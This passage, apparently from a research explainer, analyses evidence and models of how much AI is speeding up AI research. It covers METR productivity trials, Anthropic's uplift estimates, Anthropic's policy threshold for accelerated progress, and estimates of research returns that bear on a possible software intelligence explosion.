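| What gets faster | Gain | Assumption |
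|---|---|---|
| Writing a given piece of code | 8 times | – |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | Half of the work was coding, and the rest is no faster |
| Total research labor | 2.8 times | No change in staff |
| Software research | 1.8 times | No change in computing power for experiments |
| AI progress | 1.5 times | Training runs grow at the same rate as before |

One person could call this an eightfold speedup and another could call it a 1.5-fold one, and both would be right.

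### Timing people at work

Randomized trials give the most direct evidence about time saved on a task. METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, randomly selected the tasks for which experienced open-source developers could use AI. According to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), AI made the developers about 20% slower. The developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

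They also wrote more code per task when they could use AI. For the ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI allowed, Kwa gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines. At the middle estimate of 1.83, a developer who takes 20% longer per task finishes fewer tasks but writes about 1.5 times as much code per hour, so a company that counted lines of code would record a large gain.

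METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker and colleagues no longer trust its results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Some participants held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. METR believes that recent models do speed developers up, and by more than the raw data suggest.

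The trial's unit was also a problem because some developers now run several AI agents at once. If someone supervises four agents for an hour and all four finish, each task took an hour by the clock but only about 15 minutes of the developer's time.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving every participant an AI and randomly assigning which one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

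That figure compares two AIs, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they are without AI, and the gains multiply, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The figure also measures hours of human attention, not calendar time. But because everyone works on the same task, it doesn't count extra work that isn't worth doing.

In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 3-fold in speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold in the value of people's work. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, around the time of the trial that measured a slowdown, though the trial had different participants.

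Speed and value differ partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa gives the example of redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If that takes 20 hours by hand and one hour with AI, the time saved is 19 hours, but the check might be worth only one hour of a person's time.

### What eight times the code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried to work out how much of this was a real gain in productivity. The square-root formula gives 2.8 times the output per researcher, and that turns out to depend very little on how well code can substitute for other work:

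| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If more code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding as AI speeds it up, and more time on everything else. AI must then be extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code easily substitutes for other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. A 23-fold coding speedup in the first case can therefore bring almost the same gain per person as a fourfold speedup in the second.

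The estimate of 2.8 is less robust to doubts about the code itself. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the gain falls to about 2. Kwa thinks wordiness explains only a small part of the recent growth in code per person, because that figure rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code. The calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to 3.2.

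Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, which other METR staff dispute. In Greenblatt's formula it makes software research about 1.7 times as fast.

### The fourfold claim for Mythos

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, included a staff survey in which the typical respondent reported about four times the output with AI. Anthropic still concluded that AI was far from doubling its overall pace of progress. It estimated that a doubling would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what the typical respondent reported.

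Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that "4x" could mean several things. Greenblatt defines "serial labor acceleration" as how much faster everyone would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to get as much done without AI. "Parallel labor acceleration" is how many times more staff the company would need instead. A third measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, including work that nobody would have done by hand. A fourth is the share of the work that AI does.

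If everyone worked four times as fast, Greenblatt's formula gives software research 2.15 times as fast and AI progress 1.75 times as fast. If AI were instead equivalent to having four times the staff, AI progress would be only about 1.35 times as fast. This is because, at Greenblatt's median value for the parallelization penalty (λ = 0.55), quadrupling the staff is like making everyone 2.1 times as fast.

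Greenblatt calculates that doubling AI progress would take a 5.3-fold serial acceleration, and thinks the AI Futures Model would require about eightfold. He is unsure of the exponent on labor and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. An exponent of 0.3 would raise the requirement to 21-fold, still well below Anthropic's 40, and 0.7 would lower it to 3.7-fold. Anthropic may have meant only that its survey result would have to reach 40, which makes more sense if people greatly overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

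Greenblatt's own guess for serial acceleration was 1.55, which works out to AI progress being about 1.2 times as fast. If he had believed the fourfold figure, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would have moved from four years away to about 1.3. His forecast could therefore shift by almost three years depending on how a single survey question is interpreted.

METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey of this kind provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. A reader of the Redwood Research post objected to the definitions, arguing that AI changes which work a company does, so measures based on its current tasks are nearly useless. The reader found even serial acceleration an awkward comparison, because people working four times as fast without AI would still write less code than people with AI, and would spend the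 time on other things.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The trials and surveys start from individual people, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts from the rate at which models improve. METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside the company between August 12 and October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

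METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that outsiders therefore have to take more of its conclusions on trust than it would like.

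Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

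### What a point on the index is worth

Scores on Epoch AI's index rise roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each additional point corresponds to multiplying effective compute by about the same factor. Gaining points twice as fast therefore squares the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If that factor had been 31, in line with current trends, it would become about 960.

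This only works if the points are evenly spaced, and METR's result is sensitive to that assumption. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give anything from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

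The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding newer internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimizes more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make later growth look more dramatic than it was.

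A single jump can also look like a faster trend. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. A forecaster who accepts that reading should extend the trend at 1.63 rather than 1.9, because the jump may not happen again. The jump may have occurred because Mythos Preview was larger than the trend would predict. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration as a whole.

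Revenue avoids the problems of benchmarks but has its own. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company is growing faster than before.

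### Working back to labor

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from a faster pace of AI progress to the increase in labor it would require. If software gains alone doubled the pace of AI progress, software would have to improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. If labor and computing power matter about equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labor has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labor. Cotra guesses that the increase in labor is now around tenfold.

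In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, a true 12-fold serial acceleration would make AI progress 2.9 times as fast, while a 4.7-fold acceleration would be enough to make it 1.9 times as fast. The polls fit METR's result only if ideas have become much harder to find, as Cotra supposes, or if staff overestimate their gains.

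### Whether added computing power counts separately

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Hiring would raise total research labor without making anyone more productive. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

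Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it is less than half. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that if researchers become *K* times as productive, the company also increases their computing power *K*-fold. Software research then goes *K*<sup>0.55</sup> × *K*<sup>0.45</sup> = *K* times as fast.

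AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of AI progress with a fixed amount of computing power. If computing power also doubles, doubling their productivity is enough. Labor then contributes a factor of 1.46 and computing power 1.37, a split of 55% to 45% on a logarithmic scale. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for computing power, leaving 20% for everything else.

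METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can give its researchers more chips for experiments without growing its training runs any faster. An AI-written summary of the argument, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), quotes an interviewee who was no longer held up by code, only by ideas and computing power. It also describes the argument's main weakness, which is that extra chips must be bought or taken from training and serving customers, so each additional chip may cost more than the last. AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of adding computing power rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli thinks such a steep rise is unlikely.

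Growth in research computing can explain an acceleration only if it was faster than before, because growth at the earlier rate was already contributing to the earlier pace of progress. Tadepalli infers the faster growth mainly from Anthropic's incentives. Data on how companies divide their computing power would be better evidence, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing it. Figures going back to 2024 would show whether researchers' share of computing power rose when progress sped up.

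Even with perfect data, we would have to choose whether to credit AI with the extra chips as well as the extra labor. If Anthropic added the chips because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither, and on that view AI gets credit for both. If we instead ask what AI would have achieved with no extra chips, it gets credit only for the labor.

The combined effect matters when forecasting the progress of a company that can keep adding chips. A forecaster considering a software intelligence explosion should be much more careful about counting the part that comes from computing power, since companies can't keep moving chips from other uses to research forever. Tadepalli thinks the result favors rules restricting the computing power companies use for research, because such rules would slow them down more if computing power accounts for much of the speedup.

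If computing power rose along with labor, a 2.5-fold speedup in software research would take only 2.5 times the labor, rather than the roughly six times in Cotra's calculation.

### A policy threshold of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra describes two conditions for meeting it. Overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

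According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't yet believe AI made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI. This kind of speedup is a progress multiplier, whereas the policy compares the current pace with the past.

METR's October figures show how much the total speedup can differ from the progress multiplier, which compares the current pace with the pace without AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one. The progress multiplier is then 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. If AI accounts for 44%, the multiplier is about 1.3. So Anthropic could be improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, while AI makes progress well under twice as fast as it would otherwise be.

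The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's own range for October runs from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and the threshold of two means very little.

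METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic later wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic already has.

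People could also disagree about the baseline. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy specifies the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace at some point before AI contributed much, today's rate of progress would be a smaller multiple of the baseline.

People who hear that AI has made researchers twice as productive may also think that the company has reached the threshold. The estimates of how much uplift it would take differ widely:

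| What doubles | Uplift to research labor needed |
|---|---|
| Output per researcher | 2 times |
| Software research, with the same computing power (Kwa) | 3.5 times |
| AI progress (Redwood Research) | 5.3 times |
| AI progress (AI Futures Model, according to Redwood Research) | About 8 times |
| AI progress (Cotra) | 4 to 9 times at first, perhaps 10 now |
| AI progress (Anthropic's April system card) | About 40 times, on its survey's scale |

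The policy's second condition doesn't settle Tadepalli's question of whether chips that a company added because of AI should be attributed to AI. Kwa illustrates how much this could matter with a hypothetical two-year period in which computing power for research grows eightfold and AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. Research effort would rise 5.1-fold by Greenblatt's formula. AI's direct help accounts for a factor of two, which only just reaches the threshold, and computing power accounts for the remaining factor of 2.55.

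## Testing whether research progress would feed on itself

If AI doubles the pace of AI progress, progress won't necessarily keep getting faster. Suppose a company's software efficiency has been doubling every six months, and automated researchers cut that to one month. If every later doubling also takes a month, the speedup happened only once. If the next two doublings take three weeks and then two, progress is accelerating. If they take six weeks and then nine, progress is slowing again.

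Uplift figures measure the pace at one moment, so a forecaster can't use them to tell these cases apart. That requires knowing how each round of progress affects the next, which depends on the returns to research (r).

### When progress accelerates

If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles. One doubling of efficiency then takes a 1.41-fold increase in cumulative research, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. For any r, this factor is 2<sup>1/r</sup>.

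Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which do twice as much research a month. So

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>.

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the slowing case of Forethought's toy model, each doubling took three times as many papers as the last, which gives an r of 0.63. In the accelerating case, each doubling took 1.5 times as many, which gives an r of 1.7.

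Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives two examples in which the first doubling takes a month. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With an r of 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r stayed at 3, any number of doublings would fit into about 80 days, including the first.

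In the slowing case, AIs that can already do all of AI research would still improve software about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to a year of current AI progress from all sources, including new chips and higher spending. So a takeoff can be fast for a while even if r is below 1.

The condition also follows from the growth model that includes the parallelization penalty (λ). In that model, software efficiency (*A*) grows at a rate proportional to L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>, where *L* is research labor and β again reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) shows that *L* is proportional to *A* once AI does all the research, so the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. The growth rate then rises as software improves if λ is greater than β,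 which means that r, or λ ÷ β, is greater than 1.

This lets forecasters estimate r before AI does all the research. While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies and universities hire. For software to keep improving at a steady rate, the growth in L<sup>λ</sup> has to cancel out the growth in A<sup>β</sup>, so

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research labor.

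If software efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r is 1.5.

### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by data used | 1.6 |
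| Checking whether logical formulas can be satisfied | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They put the most weight on image recognition, which is closest to modern AI. The last row is the weakest. It divides a 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm by a growth rate of about 7% in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, but most of those programmers weren't trying to improve algorithms.

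After allowing for kinds of progress that these figures miss, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew quickly during the historical gains but wouldn't grow in a software intelligence explosion.

Newer estimates of r fall in a similar range. Chan and colleagues report central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% interval extends well below 1. The estimates measure research labor by counting people who have published in the field, so they miss ideas from neighboring fields. If those fields grew faster than the one counted, research labor grew more than the estimates assume and the true r is lower.

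The three estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize.

### Converting better software into more workers

In August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated r for the point at which AI takes over all of AI research. They started from the image recognition figure and adjusted it five times:

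| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Image recognition estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AIs | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger computers to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find between now and then | 1.2 |

The first adjustment depends on a human unit. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when it improves AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. More efficient training gives the company a more capable AI, so they have to decide how many extra copies that capability is worth. They assumed that doubling training efficiency is worth 2 doublings of the number of copies, which is between the 1.7 that small machine learning experiments suggest and the 2.5 that studies of human productivity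 suggest.

We could instead ignore capability and count only how many more copies the chips can run. Doubling training efficiency then gives between half a doubling and one doubling of the number of copies, because efficiency often improves less for running a model than for training it. The original estimate of 1.4 can therefore become anything from 0.7 to 3.5 from the same historical data, depending on how we convert better AIs into more AIs.

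Chan and colleagues think even a conversion like this might be inadequate, because a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in capability add more labor than any headcount shows, and r is higher.

The other large adjustment lowers r from 3 to 1.7 to account for methods that work only on large computers. Each time researchers got bigger machines, they could try easy ideas that nobody had been able to test. OpenAI's measure of efficiency largely excludes these gains because it tracks the computing needed to reach one fixed level of performance. By that measure, efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every nine months in Epoch AI's analysis, so Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 9/16.

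Their final range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They spread probability evenly across that range on a log scale, which gives r about a 60% chance of being above 1. But each adjustment is a judgment. Removing any one of the last three would raise the median well above 1.2, while removing either of the first two would lower it below 1.

### What counts as research input

Estimates of r also depend on what we count as research. Suppose a company's software efficiency and its computing power for research both triple every year, while its research staff grows 1.5-fold. With steady growth, cumulative research doubles as often as yearly research does, so we can calculate r from the yearly figures.

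Tripling is 1.58 doublings, and growing 1.5-fold is 0.58 doublings. If we count only headcount, r is 1.58 ÷ 0.58, or about 2.7. Each doubling of software would take 35% less time than the last, so progress would explode.

That calculation credits the staff with everything the extra chips contributed. Suppose instead that research input is an equal blend of labor and computing power:

research input = labor<sup>0.5</sup> × computing power<sup>0.5</sup>.

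This is the production function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. The blend doubles 1.08 times a year, the average of 0.58 and 1.58, so r is 1.58 ÷ 1.08, or about 1.5. Because r is still above 1, a forecaster could easily conclude that progress would explode.

But r above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate only if doubling software efficiency doubles the whole research input. With the chips fixed, doubling efficiency doubles the labor but leaves computing power unchanged, so the combined input rises by only half a doubling. The effective r is half of 1.46, or about 0.7, so progress slows, with each doubling of efficiency taking 14% longer than the last.

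Chan and colleagues mention that growth in computing power makes a headcount-based r too high, and that an r counting growth in every input is higher than the r that applies when only labor grows.

The result also depends on the equal weights. With these growth rates, the effective r exceeds 1 when labor's exponent is above about 0.61. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives an effective r of 0.84, slightly below 1, so progress would slow.

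The result also depends on the unit of computing power. If research depends on near-frontier experiments rather than plain FLOP, the threefold growth in computing power may have bought no extra experiments, because training runs grew too. The last row below assumes that the number of such experiments stayed constant:

| Research input | Doublings of input per year | r | Effective r with chips fixed | Length of each doubling |
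|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount alone | 0.58 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 35% shorter than the last |
| Equal blend of headcount and FLOP | 1.08 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 14% longer |
| Equal blend of headcount and near-frontier experiments | 0.29 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 20% shorter |

In the last row, experiments didn't grow in the past and wouldn't grow with fixed chips, so fixing the chips removes no source of growth, and the effective r is the same as if we had counted only headcount. However, Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggest that if near-frontier experiments are the right unit, extra labor can barely substitute for them. σ would then be close to zero instead of 1, and progress wouldn't accelerate.

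Davidson and Houlden similarly justified making only a small cut, from 4 to 3, for the lack of new computing power. They pointed out that companies haven't been able to run more experiments near the size of their largest models. Together with the cut for larger computers, fixing the chips reduces their r by a factor of 2.4, compared with 3.7 in the example with plain FLOP. Cutting r by a factor of 3.7 instead would lower their median r to about 0.8 and the chance of acceleration from about 60% to just under 40%.

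### How quickly progress would accelerate

Two forecasters can agree on r and still disagree about how quickly progress accelerates. Allowing for λ, each doubling takes

2<sup>λ(1/r − 1)</sup>

times as long as the last. A λ close to zero keeps this close to 1 whatever r is.

Chan and colleagues averaged the three newer estimates and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which gives an r of 1.39. They assumed software efficiency doubles in 4.5 months at first, and found that progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. That estimate doesn't include any one-time speedup when AI takes over the research.

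A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of researchers getting in each other's way. One possible explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers and the estimate credits people with its effects. The next table keeps r at 1.39 but tries lower exponents on labor:

| Exponent on labor | Each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Months |
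|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (Chan and colleagues) | 76% as long | 8.5 | 17 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's λ) | 90% as long | 22 | 40 |
| 0.3 (Davidson and Houlden) | 94% as long | 40 | 72 |

The 0.3 combines a λ of 0.6 with an exponent of 0.5 for labor's share of the research. At that value, software would have to become about a trillion times more efficient before progress was ten times as fast. Davidson and Houlden guess that software can improve by 6 to 16 tenfold steps before it reaches its limits, with a middle value of 11. A trillionfold improvement is 12 steps, so software would probably reach its limits before progress was ten times as fast.

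For this reason, the one-time speedup matters more than acceleration in much of their forecast. They use the scenario from Forethought's interviews, in which 30 copies replace each researcher and think 30 times as fast. In their formula, the extra copies make software progress 30<sup>0.3</sup>, or 2.8, times as fast, and the extra speed makes it 30<sup>0.5</sup>, or 5.5, times as fast. The exponents differ because λ applies only to the copies. Together, the two effects make progress about 15 times as fast. After looking at other methods, which gave figures from 5 to 28 for AIs of roughly this ability, they chose a range of 2 to 32 and a median of 8.

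They also assume that r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit. In the model, with the middle values, software progress rises from 8 times the old pace to about 9, then slows.

A steady eightfold pace would bring eight years of software progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals four years of AI progress. In the model, progress slows later in the year, which reduces the total to a little over three years. A forecaster who believed in the eightfold speedup but expected no further acceleration would therefore expect slightly more progress in the first year than the middle values give.

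When they ran the model with many combinations of values, about 60% of the runs fitted at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% fitted in at least ten. The larger jumps generally need both an r that stays above 1 and a distant limit. They also tested whether the time needed to train new models would prevent a rapid takeoff. The probabilities barely changed when each doubling of the pace used up one extra doubling of software efficiency to make training runs half as long.

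Here too, the choice between copies and speed could change the answer. After the initial jump, the model treats every software gain as extra copies and applies the parallelization penalty to it. If the gains made copies faster instead of more numerous, the penalty wouldn't apply, and r would be 1.2 ÷ 0.6, or 2. A company would probably use some of the gains for speed, so the right value of r may be between the model's value and 2.

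### A limit on useful workers

All these calculations assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. With a λ of 0.55, a company with 380 million times as many researchers would make a year's progress in ten minutes.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right, using the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test more ideas at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

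Trammell calls tools and methods like this "parallelization technology". One example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents, because it lets a single project use more copies at once. At any moment, parallelization technology limits how much research effort a project can use. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and this limit.

Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than this ceiling has, so we can learn little from past data about how quickly the ceiling rises. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of researchers could grow so fast that the ceiling becomes the main limit.

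Suppose r is 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2<sup>1/1.4</sup>, or 1.64, times as much research as the last. The number of copies doubles, but what matters is how many of them the company can use. Trammell describes three cases, which in this example work out as follows:

| Growth in the number of useful copies, per doubling of software efficiency | Result |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | Progress accelerates as the usual model predicts |
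| Between 64% and 100% | Progress accelerates, but more slowly |
| 64% | Progress is faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating |

If growth were below 64%, each doubling would take longer than the last. An r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion, but an r below 1 would still rule one out, because raising the ceiling can't make up for a lack of research effort.

At least two things create such a ceiling in AI research. Training runs and experiments contain long serial calculations, which more chips can't shorten. Researchers also have to come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together.

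Copies of an AI may be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know. Trammell therefore thinks the ceiling could jump when AI takes over research. But even if it jumps once, it may not keep rising as fast as the number of copies. Copies also tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did. However, AI companies may eventually be able to make their AIs more varied than a human team.

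The argument applies to headcount, so it is weaker for other kinds of improvement. Trammell notes that each AI could also become more intelligent and develop better research taste. A company could then make faster progress without finding a use for more copies.

Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents start repeating each other's work, and how much that size grows with better coordination tools. Giving every group the same starting point and time limit would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

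The 2026 team experiments test part of this by comparing ways of coordinating agents, but they don't measure how quickly AI agents could invent better coordination methods. For a forecast, that rate matters more than where the ceiling is now.

### Feedback through chips and the economy

Most estimates of r cover only software, but AI could also speed up chip design, chip manufacturing and the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make each other more productive. For example, better software helps hardware researchers, and vice versa. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which adds a second feedback loop.

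In this model, growth keeps accelerating if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no sector could do so alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

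The earlier example with an equal blend of labor and FLOP shows how a second loop could turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. Its effective r was 0.7 because labor doubled while computing power stayed the same. If research computing power rose by 29% each time software efficiency doubled, the blend would grow just fast enough for every doubling to take the same time. If computing power rose by more than that, progress would accelerate.

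Growth of 29% is easy when a doubling takes seven months. But as doublings get shorter, the company would need the new chips sooner each time, and factories and data centers take time to build. The simulation describes a takeoff with more ways to grow than a software intelligence explosion, some of which involve slower steps, so its six years doesn't estimate how long a software intelligence explosion would take.

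### A speedup without an explosion

Even if r is below 1, automating research still leads AI progress to settle at a faster pace, provided chips keep growing at their usual rate. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much faster, based on two effects.

First, research labor grows faster than before. A company's human staff grows as fast as it can hire, but its number of AI researchers grows with its supply of chips, and larger training runs make each AI researcher more productive.

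The second is feedback from software. Suppose new chips raise software efficiency by 1%. That adds research labor, which raises efficiency by a further r%, where r is the effective value that counts only the feedback through labor. This adds more labor and raises efficiency by another r<sup>2</sup>%, and so on. When r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r<sup>2</sup> + r<sup>3</sup> + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r).

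We can apply this to the same example, in which research computing power and the chips for running copies both triple each year. For simplicity, we ignore the effect of larger training runs on the quality of each researcher. Labor used to double 0.58 times a year and now doubles 1.58 times from new chips alone, so the research blend grows 1.46 times as fast as before, even without feedback. With an effective r of 0.73, feedback multiplies this by 1 ÷ 0.27, or 3.7, making software progress about 5.4 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, AI progress as a whole becomes about 3.2 times as fast.

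Davidson's own quick estimate was 3.3 times for software and 2.1 times overall. The difference isn't surprising, because the multiplier is very sensitive to r:

| Effective r | Feedback multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

The pace takes time to reach these levels, and it takes longer when r is close to 1. Over the first year or two, an r of 0.95 and an r of 1.05 would produce almost the same progress, and current estimates of r are far too uncertain to distinguish the two values. A forecaster who thinks r is just below 1 should still expect much faster progress as long as the company keeps getting more chips.

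## One AI workforce calculated in every unit

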